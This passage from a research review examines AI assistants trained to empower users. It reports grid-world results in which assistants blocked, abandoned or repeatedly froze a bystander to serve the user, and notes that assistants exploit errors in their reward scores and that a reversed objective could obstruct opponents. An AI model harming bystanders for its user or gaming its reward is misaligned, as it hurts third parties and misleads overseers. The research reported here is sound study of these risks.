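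If D is above zero, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander. For example, if he has 0.7 bits of influence at every step with the reference assistant and 0.6 with the trained one, D is about 4 bits over 50 steps with γ at 0.99, as in the experiments. The user and the bystander follow the same policies in both cases, so the difference comes from the assistant.

The theorem concerns trade-off actions, which raise the user's present and future empowerment and lower the bystander's. Let η be how many more of these actions the trained assistant takes than the reference one, with later actions counting for less. Let δ be the least that any of them costs the bystander, and ε the most he gains from everything else the assistant does. Yang and colleagues conclude that he ends up disempowered if

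η·δ > ε

If three extra actions each lose him at least 2 bits, he loses at least 6 bits in total, which is more than the 5 bits he gains elsewhere. This calculation mostly just adds up gains and losses, and it can't be used to predict which assistants will take such actions.

Adding up the losses from each action can also count the same loss many times, because each action's loss already includes everything that follows it. Suppose the trained assistant lets a trapped man out, which a random assistant rarely manages, and then gets in his way at every later step. He may be better off overall, but the repeated losses can add up to more than ε.

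### One hundred layouts

Yang and colleagues built a test suite called Disempower-Grid, in which a user, a bystander and an assistant share a 5-by-5 grid with walls and boxes. The two people each walk towards their own goal and get a new one whenever they reach it. Only the assistant can move boxes. Depending on its capability level, it either has to walk up to a box or can move any box from a distance. At the fourth level, it can also freeze the bystander.

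They generated 100 layouts for each level and trained assistants with one of two objectives. The first maximised the user's empowerment over three steps. The second, a stand-in for goal inference, maximised the user's chance of reaching her goal. The assistant could observe that goal, so its results assume perfect inference. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander was worse off than with an assistant that acted at random.

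| Level of capability | Empowerment | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 49% |
| 2 | 56% | 61% |
| 3 | 31% | 58% |
| 4, with freezing | 27% | 96% |

The differences between the objectives at the first two levels are small enough to be due to chance, but the differences at the last two are too large for that. The definition counts any drop in influence, however small, so the shares don't measure how much influence bystanders lost.

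Some assistants blocked the bystander's way out. In an example from the first version, the assistant stands beside a box and the user is stuck in a corner. The assistant pushes the box to the right, which frees the user but closes off the hallway the bystander needs. It never pulls the box back. Yang and colleagues point out that the user would have gained just as much if the assistant had stepped aside. The assistant blocks the bystander only because its objective gives it no reason to prefer the harmless move.

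Other assistants left a trapped bystander where he was, since freeing him would earn them no reward. In the first version, an assistant trained only on the user's empowerment interfered with the bystander more directly. It learned to freeze him for four steps at a time, and did so more often as training went on.

Goal inference probably did worst at the fourth level because a frozen bystander can't step into the user's path. An assistant whose reward depends on a single destination loses nothing by freezing him anywhere off her route. An empowering assistant has less to gain from freezing him, because he then occupies a square she might have used. More capability didn't always mean more harm, since the rate with the empowerment objective was lowest at the level where the assistant could do the most.

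These results count against any objective that covers only one person. Goal inference did no better at any level, even when the assistant knew the goal, so the results don't favour going back to it.

### What the test measures

The program that estimates influence departs from the definition. It tries each possible first move for the bystander, then moves everyone, including the assistant, at random for the remaining two steps and records where he ends up. On an open floor with five possible moves, this gives about 0.7 bits. If he could plan all three steps, he could choose among 25 squares, which is about 4.6 bits. The simulated bystander follows a computed path to his goal, so the estimate describes someone who plans much less than he does.

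These estimates assume that the assistant also moves at random, so they ignore what it has learned to do next. If it always pushed a box into the man's way as he approached, the estimate would reflect only the box's current position. It would also miss an assistant's habit of clearing his path. The user's estimate has the same faults, and it served as the empowering assistant's reward. Some of the harm may therefore come from training on a crude measure with a short horizon, which had already caused assistants to go wrong in earlier experiments.

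The choice of reference also matters. An assistant that moves at random sometimes frees a trapped man by luck, so an assistant that leaves him alone counts as disempowering him by comparison, although he is no worse off than with no assistant. The comparison can also hide harm. Suppose his empowerment is 0.7 bits with no assistant, 0.5 with a random one that keeps blocking him by accident, and 0.6 with the trained one. D is negative even though the trained assistant has reduced his empowerment by 0.1 bits. Using an assistant that does nothing as the reference would distinguish leaving him alone from harming him.

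The rates also depend on how the program generates layouts. It starts the user in a spot with few open neighbours and puts boxes around her, while the bystander gets a clear path to his first goal. This means the assistant always has boxes to move, and the bystander always has some freedom that those moves could take away. In a grid of 25 squares, moving a box out of one person's path can easily put it in another's. The experiments show that this harm is easy to produce in a crowded space, but not how often it would happen in a home or a hospital.

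### Counting the bystander's options as well

An obvious remedy is joint empowerment, in which the assistant maximises the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tested it on 110 layouts where each person had to collect a key before entering the goal. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 layouts (96 per cent), compared with 27 to 56 per cent in the main table.

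The gap is so large because the 110 layouts are variations on one hand-designed layout. The walls, boxes and starting positions stay the same, and only the keys and goals move. That layout has a narrow hallway and a box that can block it, so the assistant had nearly the same opportunity to do harm every time. In the four exceptions, the goal was in the hallway, which kept the assistant from pushing the box there. The result shows that the harm didn't depend much on what the two people wanted, but the evidence comes from only one floor plan.

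The criterion also differed. The researchers compared the first five rounds of training with the last five and counted a layout if the user's empowerment rose and the bystander's fell.

In the 106 layouts, joint empowerment left the bystander with significantly more influence than the user-only objective did. According to the main text, his influence rose over training in 52 per cent of them and didn't change significantly in the rest. The first version's appendix instead reports a rise in 51 layouts (48 per cent) and continued disempowerment in 55 (52 per cent). Either way, the changes were small. Where his influence rose, it ended about 2 per cent above the level with a random assistant, and elsewhere about 0.6 per cent below.

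When the assistant also served the bystander, the user's reward was significantly lower than with an assistant that served her alone, while the bystander's was significantly higher. In the one layout for which the researchers describe this comparison, both still did better than with a random assistant. The revised paper suggests that an assistant serving both people might be better aligned with society's values, but leaves open whose interests it should serve.

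A plain sum also becomes harder to defend as more people are present. Suppose clearing a route would give the user 1 bit and take 0.2 bits from each bystander. With equal weights, the robot clears the route if there are four bystanders but refuses if there are six. If each bystander counts for a quarter as much as the user, it refuses only when there are more than 20. The definition of empowerment doesn't determine which weight is right. The sum also ignores who already has little, so raising the user from 3 bits to 5 would justify taking a bystander from 1 bit to 0. Heitzig and Potham's formula for combining people's power would reject that trade, though someone still has to decide how strongly it protects the weakest.

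The assistant would also have to know what each bystander can do, which Yang and colleagues consider potentially unrealistic when there are many bystanders. Restricting what the assistant can do is simpler but didn't work well either. In the first version, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them helped the user less than an unrestricted one and disempowered the bystander about as much.

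### Whom to empower

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* assumes that there is one human, and notes that this is equivalent to empowering everyone except the assistant as if they were a single agent. This doesn't protect individuals, because if two people control separate things, their joint influence is the sum of their own, and giving one person 3 bits and the other none scores the same as giving each 1.5. Developers could instead choose one person to empower, which the paper describes as an easy change to the method. It warns them to choose carefully because power has been unequally distributed in the past. An assistant for a landlord and one for a tenant could run the same program and work against each other.

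The same paper warns that reversing the sign of the reward produces an agent that minimises a person's empowerment, which someone might use to handicap political opponents. Game designers had already reversed the objective to create adversaries. The reversed agent could obstruct people without knowing what they want, just as an assistant can help them without that knowledge.

Language-model assistants already affect people who don't use them, though researchers haven't measured this as a loss of empowerment. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of assistants that were built around one user but came to involve other people. It found 118 distinct risks, 94 of them supported by the studies' own evidence. Non-users filled 23 of the 123 roles recorded. In eight of those roles, the assistant handled information about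 them, for instance from a user's mailbox. In the other 15, its microphone or camera picked them up, or they were exposed to what it said or did. Voice assistants sometimes mistook a nearby speaker for the user and changed the user's request.

These figures count risks described in research papers, so they don't measure how often people are harmed. But the risks include ways bystanders can lose things that a grid experiment doesn't record. For example, if an assistant sends a man's employer quotes from his private messages, he loses privacy but can still move freely.

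### Losing influence without a harmful act

Small losses can add up when everyone has an assistant. Suppose each of 21 people has one that gives its user 1 bit and takes 0.1 bits from each of the others. Everyone gains 1 bit from their own assistant and loses 2 bits to the other 20 assistants, so everyone ends up 1 bit worse off. This happens even though each assistant helped its user and no single act did much damage.

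Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a different way for this to happen across a whole society. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on human work and thought. If AI takes over that work, the systems depend less on people, which also weakens people's ability to steer them. For example, a government funded by taxes on its citizens' labour has a reason to keep them educated and productive. If its revenue came from taxes on AI profits instead, it would have less reason to do so, or to let them vote.

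This can happen without anyone planning it, because companies adopt AI to keep up with competitors and states adopt it to keep up with other states. Kulveit and colleagues stress that the drift can continue even while every AI system does what it was asked to do. They also think remedies can move the problem elsewhere. For example, if the state supports people who have lost their wages, it gains economic leverage over them just as it stops needing their taxes. *Who's in Charge?* suggests a link to everyday use, warning that teams of people and AI could outcompete people working alone even when the teams' output no longer reflects human values.

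Training every assistant to empower its user might not prevent this. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay rich but lose their say over what the economy produces. They could have more homes, holidays and services to choose from than they do today. An assistant that counted those options would earn a rising reward while its user lost her influence over laws and industries.

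Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes the problem worse. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and resist, and this has often changed how new technologies develop. On this view, serious social conflict could begin well before AI systems can displace people, simply because people expect to be displaced.

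The objection is a good reason to doubt that people would lose power smoothly, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that resistance would become less effective, since strikes work only while employers need workers, and a state with automated police could stop protests early. Jedlička's historical examples come from societies that still depended on human labour and soldiers, so they can't establish what would happen once that dependence ended. They are more relevant to the years before then, when people could still use their leverage to slow the change or set terms for it.

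## How can one tell whether real users became more able?

The clearest evidence would come from giving people new goals or taking their assistant away, then comparing their performance with that of people who had different help or none. No published study appears to have done both with an assistant trained to empower its user. Researchers have instead scored assistants' replies, classified real conversations and tested people after withdrawing ordinary AI help.

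### Why the obvious measures mislead

The score an assistant was trained on is a poor test of it, because the assistant also learns to exploit any errors in the score, such as credit for indicator lights that the user doesn't need. Task reward avoids this problem but requires a known goal. In Overcooked, for example, counting soups gives no credit for options that would have helped a cook who wanted something else. The partners in the Overcooked tests were also simulated humans with fixed habits, so they couldn't learn, forget or come to depend on help.

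Users' approval is easy to collect, but it doesn't show that they became more able. Most of the 18 programmers who tried the Empower coding assistant preferred it, yet people can enjoy help that leaves them unable to manage alone.

The objectives have a similar gap, because they normally describe what a person can do while the assistant is there. If the storeroom robot breaks down, the woman again faces crates she can't lift, and she may have forgotten the way around them. Heitzig and Potham suggest that a robot should plan for its own breakdown, which would give it a reason to prepare her.

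### Scoring how assistants reply

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) score assistants on six behaviours that they think support human agency, which they define as a person's capacity to willfully shape her future by acting. For each behaviour, the language model GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 candidate messages from simulated users and rated their quality. The researchers kept the best 2,000, sorted them into 500 groups of similar messages and used the most typical one from each.

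They tested 25 models from five companies, released between February 2024 and August 2025.

| Behaviour | What the simulated user writes | Average score | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | A request that lacks crucial information | 24.2% | 0.0% to 81.4% |
| Avoid value manipulation | A choice between an odd personal value, such as a love of palindromes, and a conventional benefit, such as money | 42.1% | 14.5% to 66.9% |
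| Correct misinformation | A dense paragraph with one false claim and no request | 39.6% | 12.6% to 85.3% |
| Defer important decisions | A plea for the assistant to make a major life decision | 39.2% | 2.1% to 80.5% |
| Encourage learning | A question, with a request for guidance instead of the answer | 33.5% | 8.9% to 62.0% |
| Maintain social boundaries | A proposal that the assistant become, say, a partner or financial adviser | 33.0% | 9.2% to 93.5% |

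Another model, o3, graded each reply out of 10, deducting points for each fault. In one test, a statistics student asked why a measure of fit kept falling as she added variables to her model. She wanted help working it out, not a direct explanation. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked her a guiding question and suggested an experiment, which earned 10 points. Claude 3 Haiku explained the answer directly and earned none.

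Newer models weren't consistently better. Clarifying questions became much more common, but scores for social boundaries fell from 89–94 per cent for the Claude 3.5 models to 13–24 per cent for the Claude 4 models. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average across all six behaviours, at only 54.6 per cent.

To check the grading, 468 people assessed 900 of the replies. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect, 0 is what chance would produce), was 0.58 between o3 and the average human score, and 0.32 between one person and the average of the others. So o3 was closer to the average opinion than a typical participant was. But the low agreement among people suggests they had no clear shared idea of which replies support agency, although some may also have lacked the time or knowledge to judge. Three other language models ranked the assistants in nearly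 the same order as o3, so the ranking doesn't depend much on the choice of grader.

A high score doesn't show that anyone became more able, because the benchmark grades one reply to one simulated message and nobody learns anything. The learning test is also easier than the situation that matters most, in which a student just asks for the answer, as many real students will. The simulated student explicitly asks for guidance without the answer, so an assistant can score well by following instructions.

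The six behaviours also differ in how closely they relate to empowerment as a measure of influence. Sturgeon and colleagues subjectively rated each behaviour's relevance to empowerment, giving encouraging learning a 10 and avoiding value manipulation a 0. An assistant could therefore raise its average score across the behaviours without giving its user any more options. The researchers advise developers not to use assistants' scores as a training target, and they call for randomised trials of how these behaviours affect people.

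### Signs of disempowerment in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* examines about 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, the consumer site for Anthropic's assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. It looks for three ways a conversation could disempower a user. The assistant may encourage false beliefs, for example by agreeing that her neighbours are spying on her. She may let it make moral judgements for her, such as whether her partner is a bad person. Or she may hand over to it actions that should express her own values, such as writing a message to end a relationship.

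A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each kind of risk. On a test set, more than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a weak check because the scale has only four levels. A classifier that rated everything "mild" would be more than one level off only when the human's rating was "severe".

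The table gives approximate rates from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Kind of risk | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Delegated value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Delegated actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

These are rates of potential harm. Signs of actual harm were rarer. About 1 conversation in 2,100 suggested that the user had adopted a false belief, and about 1 in 5,600 suggested that the user had acted against their own values. For instance, some users sent a message the assistant had drafted and then wrote that it didn't sound like them. The true rates are probably higher, because the method detects harm only if the user mentions it in the same conversation.

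The risk depended heavily on the topic. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle according to the paper, or 9.5 per cent in Anthropic's chart. It appeared in about 5 per cent of conversations about health and wellness, and in under 1 per cent of those about software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all use. A study of coding assistants, like the one with 18 programmers, would therefore miss most of this risk.

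To look for trends, the researchers classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common, especially from about June 2025. They became more common even within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't fully explain the rise. But the trend doesn't show that the assistant became more disempowering, because the kind of person who leaves a rating may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss their problems.

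The same ratings show why approval is a poor measure of empowerment. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Approval fell below average when there were signs that a user had actually acted against her values or adopted someone else's judgement. But it stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

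Training on human preferences wouldn't necessarily make disempowering replies more common. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to invite such replies and had a preference model choose the best of up to 32 replies to each. Choosing from more replies neither reduced the share of disempowering ones nor increased it much.

### Bad outcomes without lost options

*Who's in Charge?* defines disempowerment by how accurate a person's beliefs are and how well her judgements and actions reflect her own values, not by what she is able to do. Losing a skill therefore counts as disempowerment only if it makes her beliefs less accurate or her judgements or actions less true to her values. The paper's example of a loss that doesn't count is someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation.

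Measures based on reachable states can lead to the opposite conclusion from the paper's definition. By these measures, a woman who sends a breakup message she didn't mean is no less empowered, because she had all her usual options when she chose, including writing her own message. A prisoner has very few options, but under the paper's definition she is not disempowered if she understands her situation and acts on her values. The navigator can reach all her usual destinations until the satellite signal fails, when she can no longer reach many of them.

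Goal-attainment capability falls somewhere in between. If a false belief leads someone to choose the wrong means to her goal, her capability drops, as it did when the labels on two buttons were misleading. But if an assistant changes what she values and she then achieves the new goal, the measure shows no loss. A full evaluation would need to track both her options and whether she endorses how she uses them.

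### When the help stops

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, measured what people could do after losing an AI assistant. In the first of three online experiments, they randomly assigned participants to work through 12 fraction problems with or without GPT-5. The assistant already had the solutions, so users could get an answer by asking. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone attempted three more problems alone. Pay didn't depend on correct answers and anyone could skip a problem, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up. The second experiment repeated the first with a better design, and the third used reading comprehension.

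| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone: after AI / never had AI | Skipped: after AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| 2. Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

All the differences are statistically significant except the difference in skipping in the second experiment. The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with an assistant could pass this check by copying its answers. Exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the group without AI but only 6 of the 191 in the group with it. The second experiment used an unaided test at the start instead, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6.

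Missed practice could explain the 6-point gap, because the comparison group had just practised on 11 problems while many people in the AI group had copied answers. The gap therefore doesn't mean that the assistant took away an ability people already had. The final problems were also harder than those in the initial test, so a lower score at the end doesn't prove that someone got worse.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of those who had the assistant said they mainly asked it for answers, and they later solved 65 per cent of the problems without it. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as the group without AI. But people chose how to use the assistant, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the people themselves, even though the groups had similar scores at the start.

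In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a larger effect in a task closer to ordinary work. They had 52 programmers learn Trio, a Python library that none of them had used, by completing two tasks in up to 35 minutes. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The assisted group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, although the paper gives the difference as 17 per cent. The effect of 0.74 standard deviations is large for a study of this kind and unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). The assisted group wasn't significantly faster. All of its members finished the tasks, but four of the 26 programmers without AI did not.

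Screen recordings showed that seven people asked the assistant only about concepts and fixed their own errors, and they averaged 65 per cent on the quiz. Four who had it write everything averaged 39 per cent, and four who repeatedly asked it to debug or check their code averaged 24 per cent. The groups are tiny and participants chose their own methods, but the pattern resembles the one for hints and answers.

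Other studies show that the harm isn't inevitable. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment in high-school mathematics in which unrestricted AI help improved practice scores but lowered later unaided scores, while a tutor designed to guide students largely avoided the harm. A randomised experiment in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no evidence that using AI reduced later unaided performance. Less educated participants who had used AI in the main task even did modestly better on the follow-up questions.

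Some of the harm may also be temporary. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people over four weeks as they judged news items with and without AI. Their unaided accuracy just after using the AI fell from week to week, but their accuracy at the start of each session showed no comparable decline, which suggests that they recovered between sessions. Liu and colleagues tested people only immediately after removing the assistant, so their study can't show how long the effect lasts.

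Evidence that experts lose established skills is weaker. In one study, doctors performing colonoscopies without AI found adenomas, a type of growth, in 28.4 per cent of examinations before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4 per cent afterwards. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that such a comparison can't separate lost skill from changes in effort, the mix of patients or longer-term trends.

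### A decisive comparison

None of these studies compared an assistant trained to empower people with one that infers their goals. A fair test would give both assistants to the same people for the same kinds of task. Programming would suit this test because a computer can record every action and the same tools can serve many different projects. Both assistants should start from the same language model and make suggestions of similar length, so that differences in model or length can't explain the results. The goal-inferring assistant should be able to ask questions and allow for users changing their minds. Otherwise, the test would only show that empowerment beats a weak version of goal inference.

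Each participant would draw a goal at random, and neither assistant would receive it. Some goals should be unlike any that the goal-inferring assistant trained on, because goal inference failed in earlier tests when the true goal wasn't among the candidates. Some participants should also bring their own projects, which participants couldn't do in the earlier tests with real people.

Every participant would learn two unrelated programming libraries, one with each assistant, and chance would decide the order and the pairing. A separate group would learn both without AI. This group matters because a habit of giving up, learned with one assistant, could carry over to the other half of the test. The experiment would then measure results at three points:

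1. **During use:** how many people reach their goal, how long they take and how much work they do themselves.
2. **After a change of goal:** how quickly they reach a new goal drawn halfway through, and how much of their earlier work they can still use.
3. **After withdrawal:** how many new problems they solve or skip alone, both immediately and several weeks later.

The two approaches should differ most clearly when the goal changes. At the fork in the storeroom, a robot that assumed β = 10 assigned the east door about 11 times the probability of the west door after one right turn. After three such turns, the odds would be more than 1,000 to one. If the woman then decided to go west, and the robot assumed that goals never change, it would need three turns the other way to return to even odds. A robot that had kept both routes open would lose nothing. A good goal-inferring assistant would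 adapt faster than this, and the test would show whether it adapts fast enough.

For the third stage, *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines a suitable measure, the skilling effect. This is the difference between how well people decide alone after repeated assistance and how well they would have decided without it. Comparing people with their own earlier scores isn't enough, because people may also improve without AI.

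The test would need about 400 people in each of two separate groups to reliably detect a gap of 0.2 standard deviations, the size found in Liu and colleagues' second experiment. An effect as large as Shen and Tamkin's would need only about 30 per group. Comparing each person with herself would reduce these numbers, but the test would still need a large enough group without AI.

Measuring slow changes in skill would need a longer study in real workplaces. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* proposes introducing an AI tool to teams in random order, so that researchers can compare teams that have had it for different lengths of time. Such a study could also record whether colleagues who don't use the tool lose anything, as bystanders did in the grid simulations.

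The results could still conflict. Suppose a person would solve 70 per cent of her tasks if she never had an assistant. With one she solves 95 per cent, but after months of relying on it she solves only 60 per cent alone. She still solves more tasks overall than if she had never had the assistant, as long as it is available for at least 29 per cent of them. That may be a good trade for a programmer whose assistant is almost always running, but a bad one for a doctor if the system is most likely to fail in an emergency.
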